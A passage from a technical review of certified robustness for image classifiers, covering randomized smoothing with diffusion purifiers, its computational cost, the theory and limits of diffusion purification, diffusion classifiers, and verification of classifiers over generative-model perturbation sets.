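$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}+\cdots$$

Four looks with noise of 2.0, for example, use the same budget as one look with noise of 1.0. The guidance stops once the budget is used up, and the smoothing formula holds with the total $\sigma$.

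The gains so far are modest. On 250 ImageNet images with noise of 2.0, the best version certified 32.0%, compared with 26.8% for one-shot denoising and 31.2% for DensePure, which votes over repeated full denoising. With noise of 1.0, one-shot denoising did slightly better. Shpilevskiy and colleagues tabulated results only at radius 0, where an image counts as certified if its correct label provably wins the vote, however narrowly. It is still unclear whether the advantage holds at a useful radius.

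### From $\ell_2$ to $\ell_\infty$

Most tests of purifiers use an $\ell_\infty$ limit, while Gaussian smoothing certifies $\ell_2$ balls. If each of an image's $d$ colour values changes by $\epsilon$, the image moves an $\ell_2$ distance of $\epsilon\sqrt d$. The largest $\ell_\infty$ ball covered by an $\ell_2$ certificate of radius $R$ therefore has radius $R/\sqrt d$.

| Images | Colour values | $\ell_\infty$ radius covered by $\ell_2$ radius 0.5 | $\ell_2$ radius needed for 8/255 |
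|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 2.3/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.33/255 | 12.2 |

For ImageNet, the guarantee covers any attack that changes up to about 16,000 of the 150,528 colour values by one brightness step each, but not an attack that changes all of them by one step. The 71.1% is therefore no guarantee of accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attacks in the DiffPure tests.

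On CIFAR-10, the comparison with verified networks depends on the radius. The fine-tuned pipeline of Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at 2.3/255, with 91.2% accuracy at radius 0. Kaulen's standard network certified about as many at 2/255, but its clean accuracy was nearly eight points lower. Around these radii, the smoothed pipeline is arguably better if the defender accepts probabilistic certificates, a lot of computation and a classifier trained on extra data.

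At 8/255 the order reverses, with the best DiffSmooth result more than eight points below Kaulen's network, at 27.0% for an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.75, which is just enough to cover the 8/255 ball. Large radii need heavy noise, and even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of 1.74 only if the noise level is at least 0.46. Few small images are still recognisable enough at that level to produce a nearly unanimous vote.

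### The cost of a vote

Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 pipeline processed 825 images per second on an A100 graphics card. A certificate with 100,000 noisy copies therefore takes

$$\frac{100{,}000}{825}\approx121\text{ seconds}$$

or about two minutes per image. Certifying all 10,000 test images would keep one card busy for two weeks. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues needed 553 seconds to purify 10,000 copies of one image and only 11 seconds to classify them with a small network. This is why DiffSmooth adds its extra copies after the purifier, where they are cheap.

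A defender can save time by using fewer copies. The table shows how this affects the radius at noise 0.5, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

| Copies | Time at 825 per second | Radius if 90% of copies agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 seconds | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 seconds | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 12 seconds | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 121 seconds | 0.63 | 1.91 |

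For small radii, a thousand copies work nearly as well as a hundred thousand. Larger samples help mostly with images on which the vote is almost unanimous.

Zargarbashi and colleagues replaced the certificate with a test that needs much less computation. They ran the full certification procedure on a few hundred sample images and used the results to set a confidence threshold. For each new input, the system adds noise once and approves the input if the classifier's confidence is above the threshold. Choosing the label still takes 50 noisy copies, so the total is 51 runs of the pipeline instead of thousands. With the diffusion model and BEiT, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 51.6% to 34.0%.

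The guarantee also changes. Averaged over future images, at most 5% will be both approved and successfully attacked. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is not guaranteed for any particular image or class. That may be fine for auditing a large collection, but an attacker who can choose which image to alter will choose one from that 5%.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, cut the certification time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds for a classifier without a purifier. They approximate the network near the image by a linear function, estimate how the network's scores would vary under noise, and draw the votes from that approximation. The confidence interval therefore bounds the approximation's vote share, but the theorem requires a bound on the network's actual vote share.

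Their results suggest that the two differ widely. For a network trained without noise, direct sampling at noise 0.5 found a certified majority for the correct label on 8.4% of images. The approximation reported a radius of at least 0.5 for 81.1%, which would require a vote share of at least 84% on each, so the two results can't both be true of the same network. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on one of their approximation steps, but it applies when the scores vary little and includes an unspecified constant, so their radii for noise this large are uncertified estimates.

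### Bounding the purified image itself

Sometimes the defender needs the purified image and not just a label, for instance because a person will look at it. A majority vote doesn't work for images, since no two purified copies are identical. Kumar and Goldstein's *Center Smoothing* instead runs the network on many noisy copies and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs.

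Suppose a ball of radius $\rho$ around this centre still contains more than half of the outputs after any attack of size $\epsilon$. The smallest ball containing at least half of the attacked input's outputs then has a radius of at most $\rho$. The two balls must share at least one output, because one contains more than half of them and the other at least half, so their centres are at most $2\rho$ apart. The attack can therefore move the returned image by at most $2\rho$.

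The smoothing theorem supplies $\rho$. It limits how fast the share of outputs inside any fixed ball can fall, so the defender only has to choose a ball that holds enough of them before the attack. With $\epsilon=0.5$, noise of 0.5 and Kumar and Goldstein's small safety margin, the ball must contain about 87% of the outputs. Finding the smallest such ball exactly can be very hard, so in practice Kumar and Goldstein return the sampled output with the lowest median distance to the others. The resulting bound is weaker, at $3\rho$, and holds with 99% confidence.

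For a purifier, this proves half of a split guarantee, that the returned image lies in a known ball. The other half requires the classifier to be correct on that whole ball. If 87% of purified copies lie within an $\ell_2$ distance of 2 from the centre, the ball has a radius of 6, far beyond the radii at which image classifiers have useful certificates. The method used 10,000 copies to compute the output and a million to certify it, which would take about 20 minutes per CIFAR-10 image at the speed of Carlini and colleagues' pipeline. When only the label matters, voting on labels gives a stronger result with about a tenth of the computation.

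## What the theory of diffusion purification guarantees

Randomized smoothing can certify a diffusion purifier without explaining why purification should restore the right label. To find an explanation, Xiao and colleagues worked out what an ideal diffusion purifier would do with an attacked image. Their formula is exact, but it requires the true score, which nobody has for photographs.

### Reversing the diffusion from an attacked image

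As before, the forward process turns a clean image $x$ into $\sqrt\alpha\,(x+\sigma\eta)$, where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise. If the reverse process uses the true score and starts from a noisy image, it returns each clean image with the posterior probability that this image was the original.

Suppose it starts from the attacked image $x'$, scaled by $\sqrt\alpha$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible original:

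$$\Pr(x\mid x')=\frac{p(x)\,\Pr(x'\mid x)}{\Pr(x')}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the density of clean images at $x$, and $\Pr(x'\mid x)$ is the density of the Gaussian noise that would turn $x$ into $x'$. The denominator is the same for every $x$, so

$$\Pr(x\mid x')\;\propto\;p(x)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x'\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The ideal purifier therefore treats an attack as random noise and favours images that are both common and close to the input.

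Suppose there are only two candidates. Image A shows a woman in glasses, image B shows her without them, they are a distance of 4 apart, and B is ten times as common. Let $\sigma=1$. If the attacker moves A a distance $h$ straight towards B, the odds of A over B are

$$\frac{1}{10}\exp\!\Big(\frac{(4-h)^2-h^2}{2}\Big)=\frac{1}{10}\,e^{\,8-4h}$$

Without an attack, the purifier returns A 99.7% of the time. After a move of 1 it returns A 84.5% of the time, and after a move of 1.42 the two are equally likely. For candidates a distance $D$ apart, the preferred label flips at

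$$h^*=\frac{D}{2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{D}\ln\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}$$

When two images are equally common, the purifier's output switches from one to the other at the halfway point between them, whatever the noise level. When one is more common, adding noise moves the switching point towards the rarer image. At $\sigma=2$, the formula gives $h^*=-0.30$ for image A, so the purifier would remove the woman's glasses more often than not, even without an attack.

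### The region where the label is safe

For their main theorem, Xiao and colleagues simplify the purifier so that it always returns the most probable original. Take a clean image $x_0$ with the right label and a rival $x_1$ with another label. The purifier prefers $x_0$ to $x_1$ whenever

$$(x'-x_0)\cdot(x_1-x_0)<\sigma^2\ln\frac{p(x_0)}{p(x_1)}+\frac{\|x_1-x_0\|_2^2}{2}$$

This is the flip formula for attacks in any direction. The boundary between $x_0$ and each rival is flat, so it divides space into two half-spaces. The inputs for which $x_0$ beats every rival form an intersection of such half-spaces, which is convex.

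The purifier can return any image with the right label, not just $x_0$, so the full safe region is the union of the convex regions around all such images. For example, suppose three equally common pictures lie on a line, two with glasses at 0 and 2 and one without glasses at 5. The region around the first picture ends at 2.5, but the region around the second extends to 3.5. If an attacker moves the first picture to 3, the purifier returns the second, which has the same label.

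To certify a radius, a defender has to find the largest ball around $x_0$ that fits inside this union. A union of convex sets is generally not convex, and Xiao and colleagues note that the search is typically NP-hard. The convex region around $x_0$ alone gives a lower bound that is easier to compute, namely the smallest $h^*$ over all rivals.

Even the easier bound needs the density at $x_0$ relative to the density at every image the classifier labels differently. A diffusion model can supply a lower bound on the log density at $x_0$, but the certificate would also need an upper bound at each of the other images, and both bounds would have to hold for the distribution of real photographs rather than the model's approximation of it. The theorem also assumes a smooth density over the whole space of images. If natural images lie on a lower-dimensional surface, as the usual argument for purification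 supposes, no such density exists without first adding a little noise to the data.

The simplified purifier can also disagree with the real one, because it picks the most probable original while the real one draws a random sample. Suppose one picture with glasses has weight 3 in the formula and five pictures without glasses have weight 1 each. The most probable original has glasses, but a sample has a 5/8 chance of showing none.

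### Replacing the true score with a learned one

A real purifier uses a network $s_\theta$ in place of the true score. Xiao and colleagues compare the images that the two would produce from the same attacked input, and state that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions equals the score-matching loss:

$$\frac12\int_0^t g(\tau)^2\;\mathbb E_{x_\tau\sim p_\tau}\big\|\nabla\log p_\tau(x_\tau)-s_\theta(x_\tau,\tau)\big\|_2^2\,d\tau$$

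Here $p_\tau$ is the distribution of noisy data at time $\tau$, and $g$ sets how fast the process adds noise. The theorem assumes that the density is smooth and that the score network is smooth, has a finite Lipschitz constant and grows at most linearly.

Such a bound would be useful because, by a standard inequality, a divergence of 0.02 means that the probability of any label differs by at most 10 percentage points between the ideal purifier and the learned one.

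The equation doesn't hold for an attacked image. The proof correctly begins with the error along the paths that the reverse process takes from that image, but then replaces it with the average error over noisy versions of ordinary data. The two agree only after averaging over starting points that are noisy versions of ordinary data. An average divergence of 0.01 would allow one starting point in a million to have a divergence of 10,000, and an attacker can search for that point.

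The defender also cannot determine the average score error from the training loss. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loss equals the score error plus a constant that depends on the unknown data distribution. Because the constant is positive, even a perfect network would have a loss above zero.

The theorem's starting point is also odd because it contains no fresh noise. On CIFAR-10, the total length of noise of 0.5 on each colour value is about 27.7, and almost always within 2 of that. A noise-free image is therefore unlike anything the network was trained on at that noise level. DensePure avoids this by adding noise before the reverse process, so in practice the formula describes what happens to one noisy copy, which takes the place of $x'$.

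### Bounds on the worst score error

A guarantee for the learned purifier needs a limit on the score error at every point an attack could lead to. Most of the theory of diffusion models doesn't provide one, because it concerns generating images from pure noise, where a limit on the average error is enough. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Langevin Dynamics to Score Function Error*, summarise results showing that the error in the generated distribution grows only in proportion to the average score error across noise levels.

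They also prove that a small average error in the estimated score does not guarantee good samples from other starting points. Their example uses Langevin dynamics, a sampler that repeatedly follows the score at one fixed noise level and adds a little noise. The data form a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, centred at a distance of $7\sqrt d$ from the origin. The estimated score is correct beyond $5\sqrt d$ from the origin, but within $4\sqrt d$ it points towards the origin instead of the data. The average error is exponentially small in $d$ because almost no data fall where the estimate is wrong. Yet a sampler that starts near the origin stays there for an exponentially long time.

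Cao and colleagues find the same failure when the sampler starts from real data points, if the score estimate has memorised them. These constructions are deliberately bad, and the first bad region is much further from the data than a small perturbation reaches. They still rule out any general proof that a small average error makes this sampler safe. At least one early purifier ran a simplified version of Langevin dynamics on attacked images.

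Some theory uses a worst-case error bound, but mostly as an assumption. *On diffusion-based generative models and their error bounds* (2023) reports that early work by De Bortoli and colleagues required such a bound, even though training minimises average error, and that most later analyses used average error instead.

*Minimax Optimality of Score-based Diffusion Models* (2024) proves a bound that holds at every point. The bound applies to a kernel estimator, which places a small bump on each noisy data point, and not to a neural network. It covers the error in the gradient of the density, not the error in the score, which is that gradient divided by the density. The bound grows as the noise shrinks and contains the factor $(\log n)^{5d}$ for $n$ data points. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that factor has more than 15,000 digits. The proof only requires the error to be finite and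 not grow too fast, so the bound's size is not a flaw in the paper, but a defender can't use a bound this large.

If the true score and the network both change slowly, a defender can use their Lipschitz constants to bound the network's error near any point where it has been measured. But measuring the error requires the true score, and for photographs nobody knows the true score at any point. A defender can calculate the score exactly for a finite list of images, but the ideal purifier would then return only images from that list. The defence would be a kind of nearest-neighbour classifier, and those work poorly on photographs.

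*Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (Xun, Gupta and Price, 2025) studies a problem closer to purification, which is to recover an image from a noisy measurement and a rough guess that may lie far from natural images. The method adds Gaussian noise to the guess so that it uses the learned score only on inputs similar to the score's training data. A bound on the average fourth power of the score's error is therefore enough.

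Their theorem has conditions that a defender would struggle to meet. The density must be single-peaked (log-concave) in a ball much larger than the error in the guess, and the result holds for most images drawn at random rather than for every image. The theorem also relies on the separate measurement, which the attacker can't alter, but a purifier has only the attacked image.

The benefit of noise carries over, however. Suppose 0.1% of the noisy copies of a clean image lead the reverse process somewhere the score is badly wrong. By the same argument as in the smoothing theorem, an attack as long as one standard deviation of the noise can raise that share to at most

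$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.001)+1\big)\approx1.8\%$$

Measuring the 0.1% would require the true score, which is unknown. Smoothing instead applies this calculation directly to wrong labels, which a defender can count.

The theory of deterministic purification also has to assume a good score. PurSAMERE is a deterministic purifier that searches near the input for an image that the diffusion model reconstructs well after small amounts of noise. Hoang and colleagues prove that, as the noise shrinks to zero, the search recovers a local peak of the density, under assumptions about the score model near that peak. They acknowledge that errors in a learned score can create false minima and steer the search towards flat regions to avoid them. This precaution is sensible but provides no guarantee for a particular network. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the nearest peak has the right label.

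### Which part of the pipeline an attack exploits

Kassis and colleagues argue in *DiffBreak* that Xiao and colleagues' formula fails because the score network can be attacked. They say that an attacker who follows gradients through the whole pipeline targets the score network rather than the classifier, making the score network generate adversarial images.

Their theorem starts from the probability that the pipeline gives a wrong label, averaged over all the paths $\omega$ that the reverse process might take. Changing the input changes how likely each path is:

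$$\nabla_x\Pr(\text{wrong label})=\int\Pr(\text{wrong label}\mid\omega)\;\nabla_x\,p(\omega\mid x)\,d\omega$$

In this form, the classifier's output on each path is constant, and the attack only changes the probability of each path. The proof then rewrites the same gradient as an average, over random draws, of the ordinary gradient through the purifier and classifier. With enough draws, the attacker's estimate approaches the true gradient.

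This proves that averaging gradients is a sound way to attack a random purifier, but not that the score network is at fault. The theorem describes the attack as modifying the network's weights, but the weights stay fixed and only the network's input changes. The classifier's gradient also reappears in the rewritten form, so the attack can be said to target either the purifier or the classifier, depending on which of the two equal expressions is used.

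The same derivation would apply to a purifier with a perfect score, so the theorem doesn't separate score errors from the normal behaviour of an ideal purifier. In the example of the two photographs, moving A by 1 towards B raises the chance of a wrong label from 0.3% to 15.5% even with no score error. The theorem also doesn't quantify the score error or how far an attack can get. Kassis and colleagues are still right that a learned score can be wrong where an attacker wants it to be, and their attacks defeated purification on many images.

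An older explanation is that diffusion purification is robust because of the noise that the purifier adds. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* tests this explanation on two purifiers that add noise in the same way, but only the first also draws fresh noise while denoising. When the attacker knew the noise added at the start, the second purifier lost almost all its robustness, while the first kept much of it. The first lost most of what remained when the attacker knew all the random numbers.

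Both purifiers brought the two distributions equally close together, so that theorem can't explain the difference. A much better explanation is that the attacker didn't know the random draw. In the same work, fine-tuning the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations reshaped to look more like Gaussian noise improved robustness. This training lowers the score error on the attacks it uses, but it still controls only the average error.

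### DensePure's certificates

DensePure gets its certificates from smoothing, so they would be valid even if the theory behind its design were wrong. For each noisy copy of the input, it runs the reverse process 40 times, with ten denoising steps each, and classifies the results. The most common label among the 40 counts as the copy's single vote.

The two photographs show why the inner vote helps. With noise of 1, an ideal purifier that always returned the more probable original would correctly label 92.3% of noisy copies of A. Smoothing then certifies a radius of $\Phi^{-1}(0.923)=1.42$, exactly the distance at which the label flips, without using either density. If the purifier instead returned one random sample per copy, about 90.3% of votes would be right and the radius would fall to about 1.30. Voting over 40 samples per copy recovers most of the lost radius.

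Xiao and colleagues compared DensePure with one-shot denoising on ImageNet, using the same diffusion model and classifier. The table gives certified accuracy at the best noise level for each $\ell_2$ radius.

| System | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot denoising | 74.0% | 59.8% | 47.0% | 31.0% | 19.0% |
| DensePure | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |

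The gain was larger with weaker classifiers. With a convolutional network and noise of 0.25, certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.75 rose from 48% to 61%. More denoising steps improved the results when DensePure used a vote over several samples, but made them worse when it used a single sample. Xiao and colleagues suspect that extra steps give better images but also add randomness, which the vote removes.

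All this takes 400 network evaluations per noisy copy instead of one. At the speed of Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 pipeline, a certificate based on 100,000 copies would take more than 13 hours per image instead of two minutes.

### Classifying with the diffusion model itself

A diffusion classifier has no separate purifier. It uses a diffusion model that takes a label as an extra input, and asks which label best explains the image. For each label $y$, it adds noise to the image $x$, has the model reconstruct the original on the assumption that $y$ is correct, and measures the error:

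$$E_y(x)=\frac{1}{DT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\;\mathbb E_\eta\big\|h(x+\sigma_t\eta,\,\sigma_t,\,y)-x\big\|_2^2$$

Here $h$ is the reconstruction, $D$ is the number of colour values, and the sum runs over $T$ noise levels with weights $w_t$. The classifier chooses the label with the lowest error, because the model should reconstruct a noisy image of a cat better when given the label "cat" than when given "truck".

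Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, proved that these errors have a finite Lipschitz constant. The network's own gradient could be enormous, but the formula averages over Gaussian noise, so, as in smoothing, a small move barely changes the cloud of noisy copies. The proof therefore takes the derivative of the bell curve instead of the network. If every reconstructed value lies between 0 and 1, which a designer can ensure by clipping, the constant is at most

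$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{w_t}{\sigma_t}\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}+\frac{2}{\sqrt D}\Big)$$

The bound holds for any network with clipped outputs, even an untrained one, so it doesn't depend on the worst-case score error. A bad score only makes the classifier less accurate.

The printed formula wrongly divides the term $2/\sqrt D$ by $\sigma_t$. This term comes from the $x$ outside the network, which the noise doesn't smooth. The formula therefore understates the term at noise levels above 1. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.036, compared with 0.80 for the other term, so the correction matters mainly when high noise levels have a lot of weight.

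The certified radii are very small. Even a classifier completely certain of its label could not get a radius above about 0.39, and the average on CIFAR-10 was 0.0002. Ignoring all noise levels up to 0.5 raised the average to 0.156, although the correction would probably lower that somewhat. Chen and colleagues measured much smaller gradients than the bound allows, so the true constant may be far smaller, but measurements at sampled points can't prove that it is.

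They got much larger radii by adapting the diffusion classifier to noisy images and smoothing it. Their best variant first denoises the noisy copy once. It then adds more noise to the copy, reconstructs it under each label, and checks which reconstruction comes closest to the first one. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, it did better than both purification methods:

| System | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
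|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot denoising | 73.8% | 56.2% | 41.6% | 31.0% |
| DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Noised diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

With so few images, each figure for the diffusion classifier has a margin of error of three to four points, so its lead at the larger radii could be due to chance. But it was at a disadvantage because it used only a tenth as many noisy copies as earlier work. It also needed no extra data, while the classifier in the other two systems had trained on a much larger collection of photographs. Purifying each noisy copy first and then applying an ordinary diffusion classifier gave only 68.8% at radius 0.25.

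On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the noised classifier certified 38.3% at radius 0.5, compared with 29.3% for DensePure.

The method is extremely slow because it tests every label at every noise level. With ten labels, 1,000 noise levels and 10,000 noisy copies, one CIFAR-10 certificate takes 100 million network evaluations. Using the same noisy images for every label makes the errors easier to compare, so the method needs far fewer noise levels. With 100 levels, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 fell only from 82.2% to 80.7%. For ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the classifier also discards unlikely labels early. Chen and colleagues still describe the benefits as primarily theoretical because of the computing time.

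## Verification over inputs described by a generative model

A generative model can also define the set of inputs that a robustness proof covers, instead of being part of the system that processes the image. Fog, for example, changes almost every pixel, so a foggy photograph of a street sign lies far outside any useful perturbation ball around the clear one, and nobody has a short formula for all the ways fog can look. A generative model trained on clear and foggy versions of the same images can describe these variations instead. The defender then tries to prove that the classifier correctly labels every foggy version the model can produce.

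### Learned perturbation sets

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, took their description of such variants from earlier work by Wong and Kolter. It uses a conditional variational autoencoder, whose decoder $G$ receives the clean image $x$ as well as a latent code. Two further networks look at $x$ and calculate the average code for its variants, $\mu(x)$, and the standard deviation of each entry, $\sigma(x)$. The learned perturbation set is

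$$S(x)=\{G(x,\;\mu(x)+z\,\sigma(x)):\|z\|\le\delta\}$$

The vector $z$ measures a code's distance from the average in standard deviations, so $\delta=0.1$ allows a tenth of a standard deviation. The same $\delta$ can therefore allow a lot of fog for one image or generator and very little for another. The set is centred on the average variant of $x$ rather than on $x$ itself, so it may not contain the clean image.

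For a given image, $x$, $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are all fixed, and only $z$ can vary. Joining the generator to the classifier gives a single deeper network with $z$ as its input, and the property becomes

$$f\big(G(x,\;\mu(x)+z\,\sigma(x))\big)=y\quad\text{for every }z\text{ with }\|z\|\le\delta$$

Verification over inputs described by a generative model is an ordinary robustness question, with a ball of inputs, one network and one correct label. A verifier can treat it like the joined purifier and classifier, except that the ball contains latent codes instead of images. Wong and Kolter had certified such sets by randomized smoothing, but Wu and colleagues wanted deterministic certificates.

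### Why sigmoid outputs are a problem

Image generators usually end in a sigmoid, the S-shaped function $\rho(v)=1/(1+e^{-v})$, which turns any number into a valid pixel value between 0 and 1. A digit generator has 784 sigmoids and a CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072. Verifiers can handle a ReLU exactly by splitting it into two straight-line cases, but they can't do the same for a sigmoid because every piece is still curved, however many times it is split.

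The usual remedy is to enclose the curve between two straight lines, once, before the proof starts. Suppose a sigmoid's input runs from −3 to 3. The best upper line that starts at the curve's left end has a slope of about 0.17. At $v=-1$ it allows a pixel value of 0.39, while the true value is 0.27. The verifier may then find an "attack" that needs this pixel to be 0.39, which the generator can't produce from that input. Splitting every ReLU in both networks doesn't remove this error, because it comes from the straight-line bounds on the sigmoid.

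Wu and colleagues correct the enclosure only where it has caused trouble, a strategy known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. Enclose each sigmoid between two lines and try to prove the property. If the proof succeeds, the property also holds for the real network, because the enclosure contains everything the real network can do.
2. If the verifier finds a counterexample, compare each pixel value in it with the true sigmoid. If they all match, the counterexample is real.
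3. Otherwise, add a bent line that touches the curve at the offending input and excludes the false value. Then try again.

In the example, the new upper bound passes through the true point at $v=-1$, with a slope of about 0.11 to the left of that point and about 0.24 to the right. It limits the pixel to 0.27 at that input, and at $v=0$ it falls from 0.56 to about 0.50. Wu and colleagues proved that a bent line with two pieces can always exclude a false value of this kind.

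Each bend adds another pair of cases for the verifier to check, so the method adds bends gradually rather than bending all 3,072 enclosures at the start. It adds at most 30 bent lines in the first round and doubles that limit in each later round. Verification took much longer when the researchers used detailed enclosures from the start.

The experiments used sheared MNIST digits and foggy CIFAR-10 images. For each of the first 100 correctly classified test images, $\delta$ was raised in steps of 0.02 until the verifier failed or ran past 20 minutes. The table gives the average of the largest $\delta$ proved for each image, as a range over several pairings of generator and classifier.

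| Method | MNIST, shear | CIFAR-10, fog |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds only | 0.080–0.104 | 0.120–0.219 |
| Linear bounds and case splitting | 0.106–0.139 | 0.154–0.273 |
| The same with sigmoid refinement | 0.118–0.157 | 0.172–0.287 |

Refinement increased the provable $\delta$ by 5% to 13%, a useful gain but smaller than the 25% to 41% from ordinary case splitting. Refinement also took longer. For one MNIST pairing, the average time at the largest proved $\delta$ rose from 8 to 84 seconds.

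The kind of change affected the results more than the method did. In a further test on 100 images for each kind of change, the verifier certified 99 digits against changes in brightness at $\delta=0.1$ and 89 at $\delta=0.5$. For shear, the count fell from 76 at $\delta=0.1$ to 4 at $\delta=0.2$. Some uncertified digits may be robust, since the counts include only proofs completed within 20 minutes.

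Accuracy on generated images was a poor predictor of certified robustness. Two classifiers trained by different methods labelled 78.7% and 79.5% of sheared test digits correctly, but at $\delta=0.1$ the verifier certified 37.0% of digits for one and 73.8% for the other. The highest certified percentage, 86.6%, was for a classifier trained on the generator's own variants. The certified percentages are for "targeted" robustness, which usually means ruling out one particular wrong label instead of all nine.

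### Large generators with few inputs

Verifiers have improved a lot since then. The 2026 verification competition included 72 queries about sheared digits, based on Wu and colleagues' work. Ladner and colleagues report that six tools settled all 72, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to the other 8. SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits cases, proved 53.

The competition's cGAN benchmark uses much larger networks, with between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. A conditional GAN generates the image a car's camera would see with another vehicle a given distance ahead. It has five inputs, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. A discriminator then estimates the distance from the image. Each query confines the five inputs to small ranges, and the verifier must determine whether the estimate always stays within a slightly wider range around the requested distance.

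The 21 queries cover eight networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the queries, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12.

Verification is feasible with only five inputs because a verifier can split the range of each one, which would be infeasible for an image's 3,072 colour values. Splitting each of the five ranges into four gives 1,024 small boxes. All the pixels vary less within each box, so the bounds are tighter throughout the network, however many parameters it has.

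These proofs can be hard even when the input is short. Two established tools, CORA and NNV, found counterexamples but proved none of the properties. Sampling can't replace proof, even with five inputs. SobolBox tests many well-spread points and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. It gave wrong answers on two of the 21 queries, probably because it missed counterexamples that other tools found.

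A related benchmark joins a generator of runway-camera images to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the surroundings. Eight verifiers settled all 60 queries, 59 of them with proofs.

Most of the cGAN properties that the tools settled were false. A counterexample shows that the generator and the discriminator are inconsistent, but not which is wrong. Wu and colleagues recommend that a person look at each counterexample. The classifier needs work if the image is a plausible foggy sign, and the generator needs work if the image is a smear.

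### Paths between two images

A proof is easier still if the codes lie on a single line. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image, and considered all the codes on the straight line between them. Decoding these codes gives images of a head that gradually turns. A classifier that detects baldness should give the same answer for all of these images.

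Methods that enclose the generated images in a single convex set, as most bound propagation methods do, can't prove this. Any convex set that contains the two end images also contains their average, which is two faces superimposed, and there is no reason to expect a classifier to label that image correctly.

A ReLU network bends a line only where a unit switches on or off, so an exact method can track the line of codes as a chain of straight segments. The chain is first computed in image space, then becomes longer in the space of class scores. The number of segments can grow exponentially with depth, so Mirman and colleagues' tool, ApproxLine, keeps the long segments exact and replaces groups of short neighbouring ones with boxes.

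It can also bound the fraction of the path that gets the right label. Each segment or box represents a share of the original line. If pieces making up 60% of the line certainly get the right label and pieces making up another 5% might, the true fraction is between 60% and 65%. These bounds are certain, unlike an estimate from sampled points.

The test used 100 pairs of celebrity photographs, a decoder with 74,128 neurons, and a detector of 40 attributes with 24,676 neurons. Mirman and colleagues bounded the average fraction to within 0.002 in less than 30 seconds per pair. The exact method often ran out of memory, and sampling at 99.99% confidence often reached the one-minute limit. In a version of the test on MNIST, made small enough for all the methods to run, two precise convex methods proved nothing.

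For the turning head, ApproxLine proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed constant along the whole path with each of the four autoencoders used to generate the images. When the path added a moustache to a face, 30 attributes were provably unaffected, while the "no beard" label was correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path. These bounds are tight, but an attacker who can choose any point on the path can pick one from the remaining 16.5%, where the label is wrong. Even a proof for the whole path would cover only the codes on that line, not those close to it.

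### Directions with a meaning

Moving along a straight line between two codes may also change features that the defender didn't intend to change. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, point out that a path between two views of a face might change the person's gender on the way, and a path between an upright picture and one rotated by 30 degrees might include a picture rotated by 90 degrees.

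The tool GCert starts from one image and moves the image's code in a direction that represents a single change, such as opening the eyes. To find these directions, it calculates how small changes to the code affect the generated image, then extracts directions at right angles to one another. It found about 35 for a set of high-resolution faces. GCert also retrains the generator so that the image changes gradually along each direction. For weather and artistic style, it uses a separate generator for each effect.

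GCert avoids the sigmoid problem by replacing the generator's last layer with

$$\mathrm{relu}(1-\mathrm{relu}(v))$$

This function also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, but it is piecewise linear, so a line of latent codes maps to an exact chain of line segments. For a fixed number of layers, the computation needed to find this chain grows polynomially with the width of the network instead of exponentially. The resulting description of rotations and similar changes was about 60% tighter than earlier ones.

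Yuan and colleagues call the result sound and complete, meaning that the line of codes represents every image with the intended change and no others. That depends on two properties of the generator, independence (a direction changes only one thing) and continuity (it changes that thing gradually). Training encourages continuity but doesn't guarantee it. All 10,000 of the researchers' checks on sampled points passed, which is good evidence about typical points but doesn't prove anything about the rest.

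The training method gives some reason to doubt that the generated images are true rotations. The formula for the added term appears to contain a sign error. With the sign corrected, the term pulls each intermediate image towards a pixel-by-pixel blend of the two end images. A generator that satisfied it perfectly would produce a cross-fade instead of a rotation, with two faint digits on top of each other at the halfway point. The original training objective presumably prevents this, because such images don't look real. The proof covers the images that this generator makes along the line, whether or not they are true rotations.

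### Proofs about random codes

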